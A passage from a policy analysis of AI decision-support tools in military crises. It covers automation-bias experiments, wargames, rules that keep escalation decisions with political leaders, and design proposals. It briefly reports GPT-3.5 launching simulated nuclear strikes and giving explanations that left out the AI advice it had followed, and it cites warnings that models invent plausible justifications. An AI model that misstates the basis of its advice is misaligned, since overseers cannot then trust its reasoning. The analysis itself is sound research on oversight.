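Even that last result is hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets completed about 1,180 easier trials, and about 44 per cent of these, or 519, would have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet's first answer. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include some in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If so, the figures of 44 and 45 per cent greatly overstate how often people rejected good advice.

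The cadets also responded to the description of the adviser, switching 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers called it extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they called it still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. The researchers randomised the correctness of the advice under both descriptions, so the cadets could not use the description to judge whether the advice was right, though paying attention to testing is sensible if the description is true. A supplier's claim that its system is well tested might influence officers in the same way.

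It is unclear whether military training explains the cadets' lower automation bias. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but cannot remove every difference between the groups.

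The task was also very unlike a crisis. The cadets had only seconds to identify each aircraft, but the whole survey took about 12 minutes, and the reward for completing it was 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. Each cadet worked alone, with no superior waiting for an answer and no enemy trying to deceive the tool. Cadets who doubted the advice could check the aircraft's wings and tail against the guide, but a minister who doubts a tool's assessment of troop movements may have no comparable way to check it.

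The AI's advice was also wrong about half the time, so participants had little reason to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with tools that were consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Months of good performance in routine operations could therefore make users less likely to notice when a tool fails in a crisis.

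### Recreating Petrov's position

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, with a computer warning that did not fit their other evidence. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

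Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher controlled its content. One of these groups saw reliable assessments in all of the first four crises, while the other saw one obvious failure, in which the AI rated a low-risk situation as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked reassuring, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike.

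| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI failed once in the first four crises | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

(The counts are worked out from the percentages and the total of 113.)

The reliable AI raised the share of people who launched by about 23 percentage points, though the rough 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 41 points. Across the five crises, people tended to launch once they put the risk above about 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have passed that threshold.

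Of these experiments, the one in the thesis comes closest to the danger in nuclear warning, but it has serious limits. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and the main result depends on one scenario. No group received the same warning from a human expert, so participants may have deferred to a confident adviser rather than to a machine. The cadets' similar responses to human and AI advice make this explanation more plausible.

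The researcher also ran the experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI assessment, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After four reliable assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the early-warning indicators and left out the AI assessment. A staff that asks a second model to check a warning from the first may therefore mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

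### Professionals and crisis games

Christopher Whyte, a homeland security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants worked without AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with AI that had authority to make decisions. According to VCU's Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, people hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

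This counts against the idea that any use of AI transforms how professionals handle a crisis. But the school gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large a difference the experiment could have missed. People can also behave normally while relying on bad advice, just as an officer can follow every procedure while acting on a false report.

In another of Whyte's experiments, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from four countries dealt with foreign interference in an election. The VCU Wilder School reports that most became more hesitant when they believed an AI program was directing the attack. A small group, who thought AI could eventually replace their profession, took more risks and acted against their training. An average across all participants would have hidden the smaller group's reaction, so tests of decision aids should also look for small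 groups that react in the opposite way to the majority.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has run a game with about 300 players, set in a crisis between the United States and China. Players decide how to use a new AI-enabled weapon system and what to do after something goes wrong with it. In an interview with the institution, Schneider said that, according to preliminary findings, players distrust the AI, hedge, and want some human oversight even if it makes the system less effective.

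One player's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a version in which the weapon system was 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group required a human to give the final order to fire and kept this rule however far the crisis escalated. In the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel.

These players were deciding how much authority to give a weapon, and they might still have relied heavily on advice. In the Petrov-type experiment, every participant kept the final decision, yet almost a third of those with a reliable AI still launched. A preference for human control is therefore weak evidence that people will question a tool's advice.

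Schneider's earlier games on cyber operations and nuclear command, with 580 players, suggest another route to escalation. She found that the danger came mainly from misplaced confidence rather than the fear and uncertainty expected from cyber operations. An AI-DSS could produce similar confidence by making a doubtful assessment look precise. She has also found that expertise matters more in technical games than in games about broad strategy, where undergraduates often play much like senior practitioners. If that holds for experiments with decision aids, volunteers may be reasonable substitutes for political leaders but poor ones for radar operators.

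Other crisis games, including the CSIS games of 2023, put AI on the opponent's side. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people representing NATO members played against a Russian side run by AI, which put effective pressure on them throughout. A study of decision aids would need many games, and an AI opponent could make them cheaper to run, although the results would depend on how realistically it behaved.

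### Does haste increase reliance?

Horowitz and Kahn did not make time pressure one of their hypotheses because they consider it well established by earlier research, much of it in aviation and medicine, that pressures such as time limits affect automation bias. Their data fit the view that haste increases reliance but do not test it properly. People switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft. Someone who cannot see the tail has a good reason to take advice, even with plenty of time.

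In the same rounds, people also switched to a human analyst's answer more often, by about 4.1 points, so the cause of the increase was not specific to machines. This matters for the argument from tempo because a staff that replaces its AI with a human adviser might keep the same problem.

Participants in the Petrov-type experiment had one minute and 45 seconds to decide. Anyone who read all 25 indicators had about four seconds for each, with no time left to think about the decision. People could avoid that work by following the AI, which may explain part of its influence. But all the groups had the same deadline, so the experiment did not test whether fewer people would have followed the AI with ten minutes to decide.

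Time pressure might also reduce reliance on advice. Considering advice takes time, so someone with only a few seconds may keep their first answer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the deadline while keeping the evidence and advice the same, and include trials with both correct and incorrect advice.

### Remedies and what they cost

The largest improvement in these studies came from letting people see the tool fail during training. It reduced launches in the Petrov-type experiment from 31.4 to 9.1 per cent and would take no time during a crisis. However, the AI exaggerated a low risk in both the training and the final test, so the training might not help with a different kind of error.

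Seeing the tool fail may also have lowered participants' trust too much. A simple way to estimate a tool's reliability from a short record is to add one to its successes and two to its trials, then divide the first number by the second. Four successes out of four give 5/6, or 83 per cent, and three out of four give 4/6, or 67 per cent. One failure should therefore lower a person's trust but not remove it. Yet participants who had seen the failure launched at almost the same rate as people with no AI. They may have ignored the tool entirely. The experiment did not test whether they would also have ignored a correct warning of an attack that the indicators missed.

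A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a staff disagrees with a tool 1,000 times, and the tool is right in 800 of these cases:

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 40% of 200 = 80 | 20% of 200 = 40 |
| Correct advice rejected | 10% of 800 = 80 | 20% of 800 = 160 |
| Total errors | 160 | 200 |

The remedy halves automation bias but increases the total number of errors. It is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice. That is almost certainly the case for a recommendation to launch nuclear weapons, but it may not be for a warning that a missile is approaching a ship.

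Asking people to judge before they see the advice makes them look at the evidence themselves and leaves a record of whether the advice changed their minds. But everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, so the results cannot show how much this helped. People may also defend an answer they have already given, which would make them slower to accept a correction.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The navy's TADMUS display, which lists evidence for and against a conclusion, is closer to these designs than a fluent paragraph justifying one answer.

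If software made reviewers wait 30 seconds before accepting each target, 5,000 targets a day would take an extra 42 hours of staff time, or between three and four people on 12-hour shifts. That is a small addition for a force that uses Maven at full capacity. But for officers with three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine-launched missile, the same pause would take 7 to 17 per cent of the time available. The pause would also achieve little if the reviewer spent it waiting to click "accept".

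Another option is to show advice only on request. This would keep the tool from influencing a staff's first assessment and might suit advice on courses of action, where people know they have a choice to make. It would work poorly for warnings, because people do not ask about threats they have not noticed. People who are confident but wrong would also be unlikely to ask. Neither the aircraft experiments nor the Petrov-type experiment tested pauses or advice on request, so they do not show how well either would work.

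Some over-reliance comes from orders, and changing the interface cannot correct it. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could instruct its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. They also think early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to assess Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, training reviewers to be more sceptical would have made little difference unless commanders also changed that standard.

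### From reliance to narrowing

The Petrov-type experiment partly supports the premise that a fast tempo narrows how people interpret events, since some participants acted on a confident AI warning despite reassuring evidence they could read themselves. But the experiment used only one tempo, and none of the crisis experiments isolates the effect of haste on reliance on AI. The case for that effect therefore depends on the earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn cite.

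Reliance on machine advice is also different from narrowing, in which people consider fewer explanations. The aircraft task allowed only two answers, so it could not show whether participants stopped considering a third. In the Petrov-type experiment, participants gave a probability and a decision but did not list the explanations they had considered. Someone who put the chance of attack at 67 per cent might have considered an exercise, a faulty sensor and a defensive alert, or none of these.

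To measure whether advice narrows the explanations people consider, researchers would have to record those explanations before and after the advice, and note whether people were still considering the correct one. They would need groups with and without a tool, each under long and short deadlines. If shortening the deadline caused more people to drop the correct explanation in groups with a tool than in groups without one, that would be direct evidence that the tool makes haste more dangerous.

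In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for experimental wargames that could do this. Researchers would simplify a crisis game enough to play it dozens or hundreds of times, changing one factor, such as whether players have AI decision support. Games could also show how teams respond to machine advice, which the aircraft and Petrov-type experiments did not test. A team member might raise an explanation that the tool had left out, or say nothing because everyone else agreed with the tool.

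Even a good series of games would not measure the effect of using a tool for a long time. Participants in the Petrov-type experiment saw four assessments before the one that mattered, while an intelligence officer might accept a tool's advice every day for a year before a crisis begins.

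## Rules that keep the decision to escalate with political leaders

Rules on military AI usually require a person to make the final decision. But political leaders can hold that power and still lose control of an escalation, because officers and staffs handle the evidence before it reaches the leaders.

### Four ways to lose control

Military forces may act before consulting political leaders. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. They had only minutes before the plane left their range. A tool that labelled it a threat would have given them another reason to fire.

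A tool or a staff may also shape the list of options. Suppose a planning tool ranks 40 courses of action by military value, and the staff show the president the top three, all of them strikes. The president chooses freely among those three but never sees the offer to talk, which ranked 31st. Such options may be left out without anyone intending it, since no model in Payne's games ever chose a concession.

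Sometimes leaders cannot check an assessment in time. In 1988 the regional commander agreed to the Vincennes's plan to fire, but without a live data link he could not verify that the aircraft was an F-14. A head of government who gets a one-page AI summary ten minutes before a deadline has the same problem.

Finally, an opponent may read a local act as national policy. Some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers thought the loss of the U-2 was a deliberate step by Moscow. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, Beijing would probably have assumed that Washington meant to confront it. Admitting the mistake might not help much. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, warns that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors.

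A rule that a human must approve every use of force would not have prevented these incidents, because human officers shot down the U-2 and a human commander approved the Vincennes's plan.

### Existing rules and a false intelligence report

The table compares the main American and international rules. The last column considers a case like the Chinese ship.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Decisions it covers | Would it apply to the false report? |
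|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon | Developing and using weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | The US government, as a statement of policy | Carrying out a president's nuclear decision | No |
| US-China statement (2024) | Both governments, politically but not legally | Using nuclear weapons | No |
| AI Acceleration Strategy (2026) | The Pentagon | Adopting AI, including for decision support | To the tool, but mainly to speed up its use |
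| US defence act for 2026 | The Pentagon | Assessing the AI models it uses | To the model, not to the report |
| UN resolutions | Nobody legally | Military AI in general, and AI in nuclear command | Only as general advice |
| Draft US defence acts for 2027 | Nobody yet | Lethal force, nuclear launch, reporting of AI incidents | Perhaps, after the event |

The part of Directive 3000.09 closest to decision support is its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes software that points out or ranks potential targets for an operator. The directive may therefore cover a targeting aid built into a weapon, but it does not cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports.

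The Pentagon may soon revise the directive. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Joni Ernst, who chaired the session, said that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had contemplated. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports. But his examples were autonomous mine-hunting and a space-based interceptor, both hardware. A revision that dealt only with those would not change how the directive treats intelligence reports.

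Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 calls for expanding AI decision support. One of its projects develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how each one advises in a crisis. He also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. That judgment may be sound for a supply database, where staff can correct an error the next day, but it is much harder to defend for a report that could lead to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

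The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A good assessment might have kept a weak chatbot out of intelligence work. But even a model with an excellent score will misread some cargo manifests, so someone still has to check each report.

### Commitments on nuclear weapons

In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further and promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or executing such a decision. That promise would cover early warnings, since they inform the decision. But a government could keep it with little human judgment, for example by having an officer forward a machine's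 warning without checking it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the November 2024 accord between the United States and China as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House described a narrower commitment at the time, saying that President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording allows either side to use AI to detect launches, judge the other's intentions or draft the options, as long as a person makes the decision. It also doesn't cover the conventional clashes that would probably lead to a nuclear crisis.

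General Assembly resolutions, including any adopted in the 2026 session, are recommendations and do not bind even the states that vote for them. In 2025 the Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, though several nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. Another 2025 resolution, which is more relevant to decision support, dealt with military AI more broadly and provided for talks in Geneva in 2026.

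An older rule does bind every state. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it makes no exception for software errors. Deeks argues that an AI error leading to force would probably count as a wrongful act, unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. She wants governments to say publicly how much care they must take before acting. Without such a standard, a government could call almost any check reasonable. The law would still mainly assign responsibility after force had been used, even if governments adopted one.

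### Bills in Congress

The most detailed proposals are in the Senate's draft defence act for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's review process into law and keep its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying lethal force without such judgment.

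The bill would make the phrase more specific. It would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that they have adequate data to monitor it. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which would let it answer questions such as whether AI played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work against "adaptive adversaries", although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

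Senators also included a flat ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. They left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. A tool could therefore still help choose which cities or bases appear in a president's nuclear options, which is one of the ways to lose control described above.

Incident reporting is the part of both bills that would help, modestly, with a false intelligence report. The Senate bill would create a central record of system failures and near misses, and the House bill has a programme for reporting AI incidents across the department, including incidents in everyday operation. The House version looks more likely to cover a chatbot, because the Senate's rules are mainly about weapons and force. Neither provision would have stopped aircraft from taking off towards the ship, but other commands could have learned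 from the reports about earlier mistakes of the same kind.

None of this is law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Negotiators have since been working on a final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Even if a rule is enacted, the administration might not follow it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes an administration that has denied Congress's authority to limit its power, or refused to follow some requirements of the previous act. Congress's remaining means of enforcement are hearings, impeachment and its control of money, all of which work far too slowly for a crisis.

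### Delegation in practice

No leader can approve every target. US forces struck about 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, so a president working without sleep would have had 86 seconds to approve each one. If subordinates had referred only one target in 100, the president would have had more than two hours for each of ten decisions. Political control therefore depends on subordinates referring the right targets.

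Armed forces use three kinds of orders to keep the decision to escalate with political leaders. Rules of engagement, one of the three, tell units when and against whom they may use force. Under the standing American rules, commanders always keep the right to defend their own units, but leaders can change what counts as a threat, as they did after the 1987 attack on the USS Stark.

Target approval levels set how senior an officer or official must be to authorise a strike. They often depend on expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary. Expected civilian deaths are a poor measure of escalation, because a missile that destroys an unstaffed radar may kill nobody and still blind the opponent's nuclear warning system. Using them to set approval levels also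 gives whoever estimates the deaths some influence over who decides. Under a threshold of 30, if a tool estimates 29 deaths, the strike does not go to the minister for approval. A school wrongly listed as a naval base will get a low estimate.

Withheld authorities are powers that a senior leader keeps. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers planned to attack any air-defence site in Cuba that shot down a U-2. When a site shot one down, Kennedy held back the attack, and the crisis ended the next day.

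A government could write two versions of each order in advance, so that the stricter one takes effect when leaders declare a crisis. One possible scheme is:

| Control | In routine operations | After leaders declare a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | A tool's label counts as one sign of hostile intent | A label alone never justifies firing, and a second source must be independent of the tool |
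| Target approval | The level depends on expected civilian harm | The level also depends on whether the target is near nuclear forces, warning systems or leaders |
| Withheld authorities | Nuclear weapons, entry into a new country | Also cyberattacks on command networks and the first use of any new type of weapon |
| Defence against incoming weapons | The crew decides | The crew decides |

The tool's own assessment of danger should not determine when the rules tighten, because a tool that fails to detect a crisis would leave the loose rules in place. Leaders may hesitate to declare a crisis for fear of alarming the other side, so the declaration should be secret. It should also lapse unless they renew it, because commanders who operate under crisis rules for months may learn to work around them.

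This scheme's stricter orders for China would not have applied to the Chinese ship, because the United States was at war with Iran that spring, not in a declared crisis with China. Boarding a ship that belongs to a nuclear-armed state that is not part of the war should need high-level approval even when no crisis has been declared. It isn't publicly known who approved the plan.

Referring a decision upwards is worthwhile only if it catches enough mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *c* the share of false reports that the senior person would catch, *F* the harm of acting on a false one, and *d* the harm that the delay causes if the report is true. Referral makes sense when

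(1 − *p*) × *c* × *F* > *p* × *d*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report about a cargo ship has an 80 per cent chance of being true and that a senior official would catch half of all false reports, so *c* is 0.5. If *F* is 100 and *d* is 2, the left side is 10 and the right side is 1.6, so the staff should refer the report to the official. If the report is instead about a missile that may be heading for a warship, the official has little time to check it, so *c* might be 0.1, and a delay could mean losing the ship, so *d* might be 200. With the other numbers unchanged, the left side is 2 and the right side is 160, so the crew should decide.

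If *c* is zero, referring a decision never helps, no matter how serious it is. Referral to a minister who sees only a polished report adds only a delay and a signature. Approval levels work only if the approver receives the evidence along with the request.

### When two tools react to each other

Many studies of decision support assume that only one side has a tool. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Several were for tools to gather news, social media and business data and forecast political tensions and other world events. In one request, the PLA sought software to predict "the future direction of such events", and in another, help with operational planning in response to them. Others concerned targeting, including ways to find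 American ships and submarines.

These requests are evidence of what the PLA wants, which may differ from what it has. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection also leaves out classified purchases, which would probably include the most advanced systems.

The requests still suggest how a spiral might start. Suppose an American tool recommends moving two ships as a precaution. News sites report the movement, a Chinese tool counts the articles as evidence of a worsening trend, and its users put a coastal base on alert. The American tool then detects the alert. Each staff sees the other side's move but not the recommendation that prompted it. Repeated or planted articles would make the trend look stronger.

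A simple calculation shows when such exchanges grow. Let *a* be the size of one side's response relative to the move that provoked it, and *b* the same for the other side. After *n* full exchanges, a first move of size 1 has become

(*a* × *b*)ⁿ

If both sides answer each move with one that is 10 per cent larger, *a* × *b* is 1.21. If they complete one exchange a day, leaders who meet the next morning face a move 21 per cent larger than the first. If they complete one every ten minutes, leaders who meet after two hours face a move almost ten times as large as the first. Real moves don't have a single size, so these numbers are only illustrative.

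By the same formula, the argument from tempo holds only when *a* × *b* is above 1. When it is below 1, faster exchanges make the confrontation die down sooner. One cautious side can be enough to bring it below 1. If one government answers with moves 20 per cent smaller than those it faces, while the other still answers with moves 10 per cent larger, *a* × *b* is 0.88, and after 12 exchanges the moves have shrunk to about a fifth of their original size. However, the cautious government will be less prepared than its rival if war comes anyway.

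Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. Commanders who distrust their officers may discourage them from overruling a tool, which would make an exchange harder to interrupt. But they might also use the tools to centralise decisions, which would give Beijing more control over local actions. The requests do not show which the PLA intends.

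Governments can study the problem without an opponent's cooperation. Deeks suggests that Australia and its closest intelligence partners, including the United States, test their AI systems against each other to see how they interact. Such tests could reveal whether two tools tend to amplify small moves, though the allies would have to guess how a Chinese tool works. Probasco and colleagues think that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to make binding commitments, but that talks could produce minimum technical standards.

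### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. People who attended a 2024 meeting in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI and turned the discussion to export controls. Interest in talks revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments.

On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed the agreement a day later but used the term AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither statement defined an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement set no starting date and did not specify what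 information the two sides would share.

The channel still seems to have been only a plan when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the talks was a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and none of these accounts mentions a working line.

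The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may not cover military decision support. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would need a shared threshold for telling each other. The channel might not cover a military analyst's false report, which would involve neither a company nor a hacked computer.

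The line also couldn't have prevented the boarding, because the Americans did not know about the error until shortly before the operation. It would have been useful afterwards if Beijing had believed the explanation. Suppose that China thought a mistake and a deliberate provocation equally likely, and that governments claim a mistake after 90 per cent of real mistakes and 60 per cent of provocations. The claim alone would raise the probability of a mistake only from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose the United States also released the ship and showed how the report had come about, and that governments do all three after 80 per cent of mistakes and 10 per cent of provocations. The probability would then rise to 89 per cent.

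But the false report drew on secret intercepts, and the Pentagon would be reluctant to show them to Beijing. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects such information. The channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that covered military tools would need staff who answer at any hour, and an agreement that answering a call is not a concession.

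### Does tight control invite attack?

Military officers have a strong objection to central control. An opponent who knows that a force must ask permission before firing can attack while the force waits for an answer, or cut the communication lines first. The Stark's captain held his fire, and 37 of his sailors died. Some defences leave no time for a call. Michael hopes that a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, long before a president could join a conference.

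The usual reply is to exempt defence, as in the last row of the scheme above. Shooting down an incoming missile is quick, local and much less provocative than bombing the base that launched it. Most of the acts that leaders would reserve for their own approval, such as boardings, pre-planned strikes and cyberattacks, can wait an hour with little harm.

The distinction is not always clear. An interceptor that mistook a satellite launch for an attack would destroy another country's rocket, and an attack on a missile battery that has not yet fired looks defensive only to the side that carries it out. Leaders can settle some of these cases beforehand. They might let space-based interceptors fire automatically only after they have declared a crisis, and require permission for any attack on another country's soil, even one that a commander calls defensive.

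Units need separate orders for losing contact with headquarters. They could keep full authority to defend themselves but have none to start new attacks, while named deputies take over the decisions withheld from them. A surprise attack on the leadership would then gain the opponent less. Nuclear retaliation can wait for a surviving leader to order it if submarines are safe at sea. The political scientist Benjamin Zala, writing in Erskine's collection, thinks AI could increase a state's confidence that such forces would survive. He would also limit what states do with AI-assisted warnings, giving priority to uses such as working out how forces could evade an attack.

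A harder problem is that a distant leader may know less than the officer on the spot. Referring the Vincennes's decision to Washington would have helped only if Washington had also received the airliner's true altitude.

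## Design proposals and a tool specified for both settings

Whether leaders receive the evidence in time depends partly on how armed forces design and set up their tools. Since April 2025, three organisations have published recommendations on designing and using military AI-DSS. They agree on many points, but none wrote mainly for a confrontation that has not yet become a war.

### Three proposals

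In its April 2025 framework, CSET asks commanders to examine a tool's scope, its data and how people use it. A tool that predicts where a ballistic missile will land has a narrow scope and relies on physical laws. Predicting uprisings is a broader task with no such laws to rely on and a few hundred historical examples at most. CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a tool, and to be able to withdraw it. Crews should adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

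CSET cites as a precedent the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews enable its autonomous setting only under strict conditions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, an earlier paper by the same team (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), compares such settings to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten and loosen. Units would also qualify their operators, recertify themselves regularly, appoint an officer for responsible AI and record incidents.

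Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to make one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to have operators review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. They also want suppliers to provide readable records of a model's reasoning.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC asks developers for interfaces that do not overwhelm users, that let them challenge an output, and that show how old the underlying data are and how much weight the system gives those data. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the ICRC also asks armed forces to preserve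 time for deliberation and to check outputs against another source.

| | CSET | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Varies with context and risk | Every AI-generated target, at every stage | Enough time and information to judge whether an attack is lawful |
| Explanations | Treat a language model's reasons with caution | Require readable reasoning records | Let users see how inputs led to outputs |
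| Tools that recommend actions | Acceptable within a clear, tested scope | Acceptable with accountability and testing | Particular caution |
| Testing | Frequent certification of units | Realistic simulations, including crises | Testing and legal review |

All three organisations hold people responsible for the decision, want users trained in a tool's limits and warn about automation bias under pressure. They differ most over explanations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want "faithful" reasoning records, which show how the model actually reached its answer. CSET warns that language models generate made-up justifications that match what users expect, making people more likely to accept wrong advice. A partial solution is to show the officer on watch the sources themselves and keep the reasoning records for investigators, who can compare them with other evidence after an incident.

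Reviewing every target at every stage would also take many people. If a targeting cycle had six stages and each review took five minutes, 5,000 targets a day would need 2,500 hours of work, or about 208 people on 12-hour shifts. A force could make this workable by proposing fewer targets, which may be the recommendation's practical effect.

CSET's idea of adjusting a tool to "risk tolerance" needs refining for a crisis. CSET suggests that some tools may be best suited to extreme situations, when tolerance for risk is high. A ship under missile attack is in such a situation, because doing nothing may sink it. But in a stand-off, a government may accept more danger to one ship to reduce the danger of war. A single risk setting cannot reflect both preferences, so restrictions on the tool have to depend on what the crew is about to do.

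The ICRC asks for data that represent the operating context, which is also hard to provide before two states first clash. It warns that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts.

None of the proposals fully covers a patrol in a stand-off. CSET leaves out tools for peacetime awareness and for strategic decisions, and the ICRC's recommendations are about the use of force in armed conflict. Rosen and Anderson-Samways come closest because they ask for tests in time-pressured and escalation-prone scenarios, but their review rules mainly concern targets.

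### Which recommendations have evidence behind them?

The evidence is better for the problems than for the remedies. CSET points to models of shopping and traffic that failed in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list technical failures that researchers have observed in experiments. But none of the three proposals reports a trial in which an AI officer, a certification cycle or a legal review reduced wrong decisions. CSET argues for the officer by analogy with the safety officers that military units already have.

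Researchers have tested a few related measures. Letting people see a tool fail reduced launches in the Petrov-type experiment, and the navy's TADMUS display helped teams find the contacts that mattered. The US Air Force's DASH experiments have tested how well AI tools plan.

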